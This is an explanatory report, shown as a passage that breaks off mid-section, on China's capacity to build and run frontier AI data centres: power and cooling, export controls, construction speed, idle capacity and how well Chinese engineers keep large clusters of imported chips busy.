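# China's Ability to Design and Run Frontier AI Data Centres, With and Without Foreign Inputs

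## What does it take to build and run a frontier AI data centre, and what counts as a foreign input?

A frontier AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of AI chips, which are processors that specialise in the arithmetic of AI models. Companies use these data centres to train their most capable models and then run them for users. The best-known AI chips are the GPUs made by the American company Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend series is a Chinese counterpart.

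China builds data centres on a large scale, and its electricity grid is one of the few that could power many of the largest ones. But its AI companies have relied heavily on Nvidia chips. The US government has restricted sales of those chips since 2022, and the Chinese government has pushed data centres to use domestic ones. Judging China's ability therefore requires separating its engineers' skill from the foreign inputs they have used. A foreign input is anything a data centre depends on that its owner buys or rents from outside mainland China, whether chips, components, equipment, software or computing time on machines abroad.

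A state-of-the-art AI data centre in late 2026 has about a gigawatt of power, liquid-cooled racks and several hundred thousand AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, has 824 MW. Only SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is larger than both. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

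### From the grid connection to the night shift

Companies look for electricity first when choosing a site, because distance from users adds little noticeable delay. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a long answer. A large site needs a high-voltage grid connection, its own power plant, or both. The plan at Abilene was to start with gas turbines and connect to the grid later. A substation lowers the voltage, and distribution equipment carries the current to the data halls. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages, and the plans for one of Amazon's sites for Anthropic list 238 of them.

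All of this hardware is for sale, so the builder's skill lies in getting permits, ordering early the equipment that takes longest to arrive, and coordinating thousands of workers. Build time is the clearest sign of that skill. Among the American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though some of the dates are projections. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years.

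Cooling is harder than in an ordinary data centre because the heat is more concentrated. A conventional rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it towards the outdoors. To release the heat, the operator can use a chiller with a cooling tower, which evaporates water, or an air-cooled chiller, which saves water but tends to need more electricity. The system requires purchased pumps, plates and chillers, as well as design work to match them to the racks and the local climate.

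The usual measure of that work is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total power divided by its IT power, with 1.0 as the ideal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more, and 1.09 for Google's in 2025. These are averages over time, and the peak figure, which determines how large a grid connection a site needs, is somewhat higher because hot days demand more cooling. PUE also doesn't measure what the computers are doing, so a hall of idle chips can have an excellent PUE. interface's *From Chips to Grids* criticises this gap in European monitoring rules.

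The chips are the most expensive purchase. Each chip package contains a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data quickly. Without enough HBM, the processor sits idle while it waits for data. Epoch AI's cost model estimates a total of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About two thirds of that, $26 billion, is for servers and networks, the equipment that export controls mainly target. The other $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works.

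Two networks join the chips. The scale-up network links a limited group so tightly that they work almost as one machine; in the NVL72, the group is the rack's 72 chips. Engineers call such a group a supernode, whether it fills one rack or several, and Huawei sells its own as the SuperPoD. The slower scale-out network joins many groups into a cluster. Operators buy the switches, cables and optical parts, but rely on their engineers to plan the layout and handle congestion. Switches may be a large foreign input, though a less visible one than chips. A Chinese government survey found that the American company Broadcom could account for up to 90% of the switches in state-controlled data centres, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Standard's *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

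Cluster software divides a training job among the chips. The chips must exchange results after each step before the next can start, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands. The software has to detect the fault, bring in a spare and resume from the last saved copy of the model. Operators develop most of this themselves, but the chip's maker supplies the layer that lets programmers use the chip, such as CUDA for Nvidia or CANN for Huawei's Ascend. Engineers who have spent years tuning their programs for CUDA lose part of that work when they switch to another maker's chips. The last layer is the staff who replace failed parts, trace network faults and keep the coolant flowing around the clock. A firm can hire such people, but training them requires large clusters.

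### How much useful computing a site delivers

A short identity ties these layers together:

useful computing = number of chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation

The number of chips has two limits. One is how many the owner can obtain. The other is electrical:

number of chips ≤ IT power ÷ power per chip

Power per chip here includes the chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory, storage and switches around it. For Nvidia's recent racks, Epoch AI calculates this total by multiplying the chip's own rated power by 1.74.

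The common unit for the first two terms of the identity is the H100-equivalent, the peak 8-bit performance of one H100, a chip Nvidia announced in 2022. That peak is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A site's size is its total peak performance divided by that figure. Abilene comes to about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, but it holds only roughly 400,000 physical chips if they are all of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, since each of those counts for about two and a half H100s. The unit measures only arithmetic performance, so two sites of equal size can differ a good deal in memory and networking, and therefore in what they can train.

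Utilisation is the term that depends most on operating skill. For training, engineers measure it as model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that a run turns into useful model computation. Training a conventional language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or fragment of one) in the training text. MFU is therefore about six times the number of parameters, multiplied by the tokens the cluster processes each second and divided by the combined peak of its chips. Work that the chips repeat to save memory does not count as useful. An H100's peak is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so measuring the same run against the 8-bit peak halves its MFU. Engineers often quote MFU only for the hours when a run is going well, in which case time lost to breakdowns must be subtracted separately.

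Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* estimates that a server with eight H200 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 12,500 servers and 125 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's multiplier for that generation of server, 1.82 times the chip's own 700 watts, gives about 127 MW. The H200 has more memory than Nvidia's H100 but the same peak arithmetic, so at an MFU of 30% the cluster does the useful work of 30,000 H100s at full peak. A better team that reached 40% would get the work of 40,000 from the same hardware. The first team would need about 33,000 more chips to match that.

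With a fixed grid connection of 200 MW, a data centre can run about 99,000 H200s at a PUE of 1.62, the average in Hong Kong, or about 147,000 at Google's 1.09. The better cooling makes room for nearly 50% more chips, but this only helps an owner who can get them. Trivium China's *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* describes the United States as rich in chips and short of power, and China as the reverse. Where chips are scarce, a low PUE saves money but adds little computing, so high utilisation is more valuable.

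Chip quality affects both how much computing each chip can do at its peak and how much power that computing takes. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, which mainly uses Nvidia chips, has about 769,000 H100-equivalents on 636 MW at its Fairwater site in Atlanta, or roughly 1,200 per megawatt. Amazon, which uses its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle, has 818,000 on 1,037 MW, or roughly 800 per megawatt. Amazon's site has the larger total because it has more electricity, and a Chinese firm can also make up for weaker chips by using more power. System design can also help, since a larger supernode lets more of the weaker chips work together on one task.

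Skill can improve a data centre's performance only so far, because MFU cannot exceed 100%, and in practice stays well below that, and PUE cannot fall below 1.0. Chip supply has no such limit, and differences in it can be enormous. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview, the co-host Aqib Zakaria put the stock of Chinese-designed chips in China at about one million H100-equivalents and the American stock at upwards of thirty million. Zakaria called all such numbers hazy, but even if the true ratio is only ten to one, a third of what these estimates imply, no improvement in utilisation would close the gap.

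### Four levels of access

How capable Chinese firms look depends on which inputs they can buy. Four access levels separate the cases.

| Access level | What Chinese firms cannot import | What they build with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The best hardware on the world market |
| 2 | AI chips | Chinese AI chips, with foreign memory, switches and other components where useful |
| 3 | AI chips and components | Chinese chips and components, which factories may still make on imported tools |
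| 4 | AI chips, components, chipmaking tools and the servicing of tools | What Chinese tools can make, plus the output of foreign tools already in the country for as long as they run |

Chinese firms' rental of Nvidia chips in other countries counts as level 1, even though no chips enter China. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms.

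At level 1, any firm with enough money can buy the same chips, so builders differ mainly in build time, PUE, network design and utilisation. A country with strong construction firms and good software engineers can rank near the top. At levels 3 and 4, the number of chips and their peak performance depend on industries that data-centre engineers don't control, chiefly memory and chipmaking. The same team would therefore deliver far less computing. Its utilisation would probably fall too, at least at first, because its programs and experience fit the old hardware.

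Huawei's Ascend 950 shows why level 4 needs its own row. Huawei designs the chip and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes it, so it counts as domestic. But SMIC prints its circuits with imported deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which use light to project patterns onto silicon. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry guess that only about 40% of the chips SMIC makes this way are usable, compared with a normal 80%. At that rate, a factory needs twice as many silicon wafers and twice the machine time for each working chip. The same article cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines.

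Those machines would remain after a ban, as would the Nvidia chips already in Chinese racks. A cut-off would first stop new supply, and the existing stock would become less useful later as parts fail and rivals move on to better models. A statement about level 3 or 4 should therefore specify how long after the cut-off it applies, because the first year would look very different from the fifth.

### Restrictions from Washington and Beijing

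American controls initially focused on finished chips, then expanded to cover more of the technology used to make them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required licences for advanced AI chips and some chipmaking equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia made slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. The department restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then released the weaker H20. In December 2024 the department added country-wide controls on HBM and on equipment for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to logic. By then the Netherlands had also barred the Dutch company ASML from sending China its lithography machines, starting with the most advanced in 2019 and adding the better DUV models in 2023.

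US policy then changed several times. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. The US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China in spring 2025, then approved sales again in August on condition that it received 15% of the proceeds. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. A rule issued in January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and required the chips to be tested in the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff on their way to China, according to Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have also needed a licence to provide advanced chips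 to any data centre in the world that rents significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Beijing was tightening its own rules over the same period. South China Morning Post's *China mandates more domestic AI chips for data centres* reported in August 2025 that publicly owned computing hubs were required to get more than half their chips from domestic producers, a demand that grew out of Shanghai guidelines from March 2024. That November, Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) carried a Reuters report of a stricter order. New data centres with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips, and those less than 30% complete must remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Projects further along would be decided case by case. Trivium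 China points out that the order applies widely because most Chinese data centres take some state money, and that the government has room to relax it quietly because it never published it as a regulation. A draft plan for a national computing network, described in TechRadar's *China wants to spend nearly $300 billion on a national data center*, would require at least 80% of the network's technology to be domestic.

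Both US and Chinese policies limit Chinese firms' access to Nvidia's H200 chip. The US government licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but China's main planning agency insisted on approving every purchase, and by August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 chips. In November some 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Chinese firms therefore work somewhere between levels 1 and 2, partly because of their own government's policy.

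The MATCH Act would go further towards level 4 than any other American proposal. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would stop ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China. The bill would extend the ban to most of the DUV machines that China can still buy, and give allied governments eight months to adopt the same limits. In early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

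## How well do Chinese firms build the facilities themselves?

China has the second-largest data-centre industry in the world. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts its capacity at more than 24 gigawatts (GW), against 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and over 60 operators, building by building. It includes ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14 GW, and the rest of Asia about 15 GW. Chinese developers have set dates for roughly another 20 GW and announced some 30 GW beyond that.

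State-owned telecom carriers held most of the market in the 2010s and still own about a third of it. Private landlords such as GDS and VNET build halls and lease them to internet companies. GDS and VNET signed 1.3 GW of orders in the first half of 2026, but they have won barely a third of what ByteDance and Alibaba have ordered since 2024. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity and is the landlords' most important customer. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* reports the SemiAnalysis estimates below, which are for the end of 2026.

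| Company | Capacity in China | Rented or self-built |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5.3 GW | Nearly all rented |
| Alibaba | 3.9 GW | More rented than self-built |
| Tencent | 2.4 GW | Roughly equal |
| Baidu | 1.1 GW | More rented than self-built |
| Huawei | 1.0 GW | Nearly all self-built |

Much of the skill in construction therefore lies with landlords and their contractors, not with the companies that train the models.

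Published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. Everlyn and colleagues point out that ByteDance is private, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that most of the records are in Chinese. Differences in what analysts count probably widen the spread. For example, an analyst could honestly report any of three figures as the capacity of Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing where much of the new construction is going on. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (Global Times) reports that the city's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about half a gigawatt. *全国500座智算中心* (Saige Dadao, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the country's AI computing centres, gives about 1.2 GW online in 2025 and 12.5 GW in operation or planned by June 2026.

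Electricity use gives a rough check on the national total. Chinese data centres consumed 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*. That is an average of 19 GW including cooling, or perhaps 14 GW for the computers alone. A fleet of 24 GW in September 2026 is roughly consistent with this, because the fleet had grown since 2025 and few data centres run at full load. An estimate several times higher or lower would be hard to reconcile with it.

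### From the grid to the rack

Prefabrication is one way to build quickly. A factory assembles and tests units of pumps, switchgear or batteries while the building is still going up, and the site crew connects them after delivery. Tencent was using its third generation of modular design in 2014. Parvathy S's *Huawei Releases AI Data Center Reference Design White Paper* describes the reference designs Huawei now offers, which turn much of the engineering into standard products.

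SemiAnalysis has published two seemingly conflicting accounts of Chinese practice. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues described modular data centres as the standard approach. In November, *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) said that Chinese builders rarely take a fully modular approach because labour is so plentiful. Moving work into a factory saves less money where wages are low. Both accounts can be true if builders buy factory-made power and cooling units but build the rest on site.

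Tan and colleagues visited Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab that the wind-turbine maker Envision is building for two internet companies. Envision plans up to 800 megawatts (MW) of IT power there by the end of 2027, about as much as at Abilene, and also supplies much of the electricity. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports 420 MW of wind capacity for the first two phases, which will need about 240 MW. Given the local wind, the turbines should average 35% to 40% of their maximum output, or 147 to 168 MW, which is consistent with Envision's aim to cover over 60% of demand from wind. Four-hour batteries help when the wind drops, but they cannot power the site through a calm day, so it still needs the grid.

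A conventional data centre converts power several times between the grid and the chips. Transformers lower the voltage, a backup system converts alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC) for its batteries and back, and power supplies near the servers convert it to DC again. Each step loses some energy and takes up space. In one 5 MW hall at Galaxy, solid-state transformers, which use power electronics rather than only coils and an iron core, convert 10,000-volt AC directly to 800-volt DC for the racks.

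The higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. A 100-kilowatt rack needs 125 amperes at 800 volts but more than 2,000 at 48 volts. Heat loss in a cable rises with the square of the current, so designers using the lower voltage need far more copper. Nvidia is promoting 800-volt DC for its own future racks, so Envision's engineers are early in an international trend. But the hall is less than 1% of the planned campus, and SemiAnalysis gave no measurement of any gain in efficiency.

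Galaxy's cooling system is also unusual in that air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers share one water loop and the campus has no central chiller plant. Ulanqab's climate makes this much easier, because the average temperature is just over 4°C and outdoor air can cool the servers for nearly ten months of the year. The cloud company UCloud uses air-cooled chillers there that also draw on cold outside air, which reduces its need for cooling towers and water, according to Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*. Huawei's Horinger campus, also in Inner Mongolia, does use cooling towers.

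China's National Data Administration reported an average PUE of 1.34 for "ultra-large" facilities at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. That is better than the 1.44 average for large data centres but worse than Google's 1.09. From a 100 MW supply, a PUE of 1.34 leaves about 75 MW for computers, while Google's leaves about 92 MW. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Google is one of the best American operators and the Chinese figure is a national average. Xataka gives a PUE below 1.15 for Ulanqab, which would leave about 87 MW, though this is partly due to the cold climate. China's largest sites therefore seem to have ordinary to good cooling on average, and the best come fairly close to Google.

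### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Government policy has influenced where companies build. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme aims to move computing from the crowded eastern cities to inland regions with spare land and electricity. The Jamestown Foundation traces it to a plan that four national agencies issued in May 2021. The planners chose eight hubs, and construction began in 2022. Tasks that need an immediate response were to stay in the east, while model training and storage could move west. New projects in the hubs must cover more than 80% of their electricity use with renewable power, either directly or by buying certificates, according to BloombergNEF research reported by Inc. Russia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also promotes dedicated lines from wind and solar plants to data centres.

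In the ChinaTalk article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, Irene and Nick argue that the programme has moved computing west much less than its name implies. Four of its eight hubs surround big cities. Their list of where the capacity is starts with Hebei, the province around Beijing, followed by coastal Guangdong and Jiangsu. They also think planners overrated cheap electricity, citing an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5% of a large AI site's costs over three years.

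Olcott and Wu report in *الصين تسابق الزمن لبناء المزيد من مراكز البيانات* that data centres pay about 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity in Ulanqab and 0.80 yuan in Beijing. A site with a steady draw of 100 MW would therefore save about 387 million yuan ($57 million) a year by moving from Beijing to Ulanqab. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of cost per gigawatt, the site's chips, buildings and equipment would cost roughly $3 billion, so the annual saving would be less than 2% of that amount.

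Newer projects fit the programme's name better. BloombergNEF found in September 2026 that more than half of China's data-centre projects were in the north and northwest, and it expects the region to have the largest share of computing capacity by 2028. Irene and Nick used figures published in 2025 for existing sites, so the two findings don't conflict. Ulanqab, unlike most inland cities, is also close to Beijing. In The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*, Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centres, puts the round-trip network delay between the two cities at about four milliseconds. Wang says e-commerce and payments used to keep the company's sites near their users, but AI training tolerates a little more delay and needs far more power per rack. The move to Inner Mongolia is thus partly a sound engineering choice that Alibaba might have made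 without the policy.

### Twelve months or two years

Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months. Envision, for example, delivered the first 120 MW of Galaxy within a year. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is based mainly on satellite images, found that earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to running at nearly full capacity. A similar Huawei building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days.

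These measurements end at different points. In the industry, "delivery" normally means that a landlord hands over a hall with working power and cooling, and the tenant still has to install and test the servers. Epoch AI includes this period and counts a building as operational when it sees signs of activity, such as turning fans on the cooling towers. Sean (2026) reports in *GDS Q3 2026* that GDS's halls take 12 months to fill. A year of construction plus a year of filling is about the two years at Horinger, so SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI may both be right.

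Installing servers shouldn't take a whole year, however, and Epoch AI allows three months for it. A chip shortage is one plausible reason for the remaining time. In July 2026 Goldman Sachs reported that Chinese customers were taking up new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed at Horinger. Huawei had finished the structure of Building 4 by February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, and most of the landscaping by June, but Epoch AI did not judge the building operational until May 2026. Huawei could have lacked chips to put in it, but a crane still stood over the building in March 2026, so the cooling work was late as well. Building 2's shell was under construction in February 2025 and did not look structurally complete until June 2026, a delay that missing servers cannot directly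 explain. Huawei could have built both more slowly because it expected chips to arrive late, but satellite images cannot show whether it did.

According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, the first five buildings at VNET's Ulanqab campus each took roughly a year from land clearing to operation, although its dates for Building 1 are 15 months apart. The next four are likely to take about two years. The company, site and climate were the same, so the slowdown seems more likely to come from a change in orders, money or expected chip supply than from a loss of skill. The one-year figure may itself be too optimistic, because Epoch AI mostly assumed that servers in these buildings were running three months after the structure was complete, so the figure would miss any longer wait for chips.

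American builders take somewhat longer than Chinese builders on average, but the fastest are at least as quick. Goldman Sachs expects many projects in Ulanqab to take 12 to 18 months, compared with a typical 18 to 24 in the United States, according to Olcott and Wu. Yet xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for its Colossus 2 site in March 2025, and by late August, less than six months later, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool roughly 200 MW. However, xAI had the advantage of an existing building. A 100 MW phase is also easier to build than a gigawatt campus. Galaxy will be a better test of Chinese speed if Envision completes all 800 MW by the end of 2027.

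### Skill and circumstance

Electricity is probably Chinese builders' greatest advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times the American total. It cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Builders facing that wait can avoid it only by generating their own power. Inner Mongolia has 117 GW of wind turbines and about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants, and its western half has a separate grid whose authorities let some data centres connect directly to power plants.

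BloombergNEF found that in some regions of China, connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. Water may also become a problem in Ulanqab, which is prone to drought.

Labour is abundant too. One development zone in Ulanqab had 22 computing projects under construction in September 2026 and nearly 30,000 construction workers, or about 1,400 per project. Developers also face little local resistance. In CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres*, a farmer reported receiving more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for 0.7 hectares, and several residents in other reports welcomed the new business. Their views are hard to weigh because, as The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* notes, the Chinese government tightly controls dissent. Whether or not residents support the projects, protests and lawsuits rarely delay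 construction.

Suppliers also help finance landlords' construction. Sean reports that GDS will build about 12 billion yuan of data centres in 2026 but pay only 8.5 billion yuan that year. Its builders and equipment makers are in effect lending it the rest. This lets GDS build faster than its cash would allow, but puts the suppliers at risk if tenants are slow to arrive.

Tan and colleagues put the cost of Galaxy's first phase at a fifth of the American level. Experts cited in CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* give the same ratio for Chinese data centres generally and attribute it largely to land and labour. Epoch AI estimates that buildings, land and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt. If the same ratio applies to them, the saving would be about $9.6 billion per gigawatt, or a quarter of the total cost of a site whose chips cost the same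 as in America. A firm with too few chips cannot use that saving to get more computing if nobody will sell it any.

Chinese engineers needed skill as well as cheap labour and plentiful electricity to build a cooling loop without central chillers and to keep 22 neighbouring projects supplied with transformers. Contractors also learn where the delays are by building the same kind of hall many times. But Colossus 2 suggests that American teams can build just as fast when they find a way around the grid and the permits. The evidence supports the view that Chinese construction skill is at the international frontier, but it doesn't establish that Chinese builders are more skilled than American ones, since most of their lead in speed and cost has other sources.

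### Why so many centres stand idle

Many Chinese data centres are partly empty, which seems to contradict this favourable picture. In early 2025, MIT Technology Review cited local sources saying that up to 80% of new capacity was unused, a figure repeated in TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts utilisation at 20% to 30% for some sites in western China, against an official goal of over 60%.

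Such figures don't distinguish between halls that lack servers and halls whose servers nobody is using. Ulanqab has 720,000 server racks, of which 460,000 (about 64%) are in operation. Horinger's reported occupancy is about 76%. Irene and Nick describe a western centre that had both problems. Fewer than half its racks had servers, and utilisation of those servers was below 30%, so the centre was doing less than 15% of the work it had space for.

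Empty halls are a less serious waste than idle chips, because China doesn't have enough chips. The central government has openly told local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*), so some vacancy is intentional. A finished hall is also useful to a firm that suddenly receives a large shipment of chips.

The best national figure on idle chips comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. According to Saige Dadao, the institute found that AI computing centres offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. A research arm of the server maker Inspur estimates average use at about 30%. Yet Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said that almost no chips in the company's cloud servers are idle.

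These claims may be compatible, because the institute's figure probably leaves out much of the computing that large internet companies run for themselves. One chip running all year provides 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion chip-hours is the output of only about 434,000 chips. China has many more than that. The estimate of about a million H100-equivalents for Chinese-designed chips alone implies more than a million physical chips, because most are weaker than an H100. If the figure does omit much of these companies' own computing, it describes the centres that sell computing to others and is weak evidence about ByteDance or Alibaba.

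Many of those centres exist because local officials wanted them. According to Saige Dadao, governments judge officials by measures such as money invested and number of racks, while AI companies care about things like how reliable a cluster is and how much it costs to run a model. A half-empty building can score well on every official measure. Governments and companies issued 458 tenders for AI computing centres in 2024, and one county, Dong'a in Shandong, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that the coastal town of Shatian announced a computing park costing 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion) in 2026. President Xi Jinping has publicly asked whether every province needs to develop AI and computing.

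Some buildings were also unsuitable for AI. SemiAnalysis says the Chinese industry grew by serving retail customers, who rent a few racks each, whereas American builders had years of experience with enormous campuses for a handful of tenants. A hall built for conventional racks cannot take modern AI racks without new power and cooling equipment. AIwire (2025) reports that Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, also considered some facilities poorly suited to current needs and expected the government to hand them to more capable operators.

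Even suitable hardware is of little use if its owner cannot make it work together. According to OODA Loop's *China taps tech talent to boost AI data centre boom*, a Beijing chip investor told the Financial Times in early 2025 that the bottleneck was no longer getting chips but joining them into a cluster. By then, local governments had hired specialists, including the start-ups Infinigence AI and SiliconFlow and the technology company Merit Interactive, to help put state-owned centres to use. The investor spoke before chips became as scarce as they were in 2026, but software still causes trouble. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the idle lower-end capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers, even as advanced capacity runs short.

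Experienced staff are unevenly spread across the country. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 industry report in which North, East and South China had 87.5% of data-centre workers. North China normally includes Inner Mongolia, so Ulanqab, a city there, can recruit from around Beijing more easily than Gansu or Guizhou can.

The central government has responded by requiring large projects to get its approval before construction. Cities whose existing data centres run at less than half capacity are not supposed to get new large ones. The government is also setting up a national platform through which customers could rent spare computing anywhere in the country. By the end of 2025 the platform could schedule 110,000 petaflops, about 7% of the government's reported figure for national AI computing. Tom's Hardware names network delay and the variety of hardware as obstacles. A customer whose program runs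 on one maker's chips cannot easily move it to another's, and joining many small centres by long-distance cable does not turn them into one large training cluster.

The idle centres are therefore evidence of unevenly spread skill and poor incentives more than of a national lack of skill. ByteDance keeps renting more halls, and DeepSeek and the AI company Z.ai are building sites of a gigawatt or more in Inner Mongolia. They would have no reason to do so if Chinese engineers in general could not fill and run AI data centres. For training frontier models, the best few firms matter more than the average county. Still, 2.4 billion chip-hours went unused in 2025, equal to a full year's work from about 274,000 chips. Better operators could have used many of those hours, though some of the chips were probably too old or too scattered for frontier training.

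## How well do Chinese engineers run large clusters of imported chips?

Since 2024, engineers at ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have published detailed accounts of running thousands of Nvidia chips as one machine. Their results are the most direct evidence of Chinese skill at access level 1, where firms can buy foreign inputs freely. They don't match that level exactly, because some of these teams had to use the slower chips that Nvidia made for China. The half-empty computing centres in western China are little evidence of how well the country's best operators perform.

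### Why large clusters keep stopping

Suppose that each chip fails on average once every five years (43,800 hours). A cluster of 10,000 chips then has a failure about every 4.4 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes. One failure usually stops the whole run. The table shows how much time the owner loses if it takes ten minutes to find the fault, replace the machine and restart.

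| Chips | Average time between failures | Time lost with a ten-minute recovery | Recovery time needed to lose only 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 3.7% | 8 minutes |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 28% | 49 seconds |

The owner of the larger cluster gets the work of only about 72,000 chips.

Restarting also throws away all work since the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Some teams have saved a checkpoint only every 30 minutes, because saving interrupts training. If 100,000 chips fail at random at the rate above, only about a third of attempts will last the 30 minutes to the next checkpoint. The run would lose nearly half of its computing this way, not counting recovery time.

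The five-year assumption is realistic. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. That is one failure per chip every 5.2 years, including faults in the surrounding hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

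Some faults slow a run without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. A single bad link can therefore waste more computing than a fault that stops the run outright.

### Keeping the chips busy

A chip sits idle while it waits for another chip's results. The main remedy is to overlap communication with computation, so that each chip sends one set of results while it calculates the next. This works only if the next calculation doesn't need the data in transit, so engineers have to go through the program one exchange at a time and rearrange it.

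*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance did this. Its system splits the work in three ways at once. Groups of chips hold complete copies of the model and train on different text. Within each copy, different servers hold different layers, and the chips inside a server share the arithmetic of each layer. Exchanges within a layer are the hardest to overlap with computation, because the layer can't finish without all its parts. The engineers cut the large multiplications into pieces so that a chip could send the result of one piece while it worked on another.

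ByteDance trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 Nvidia Ampere chips and reached a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 55.2%. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training software, reached 41.2% on the same cluster. ByteDance therefore got about a third more work from the same hardware. To match that, Megatron-LM would have needed about 4,200 more chips at the same MFU.

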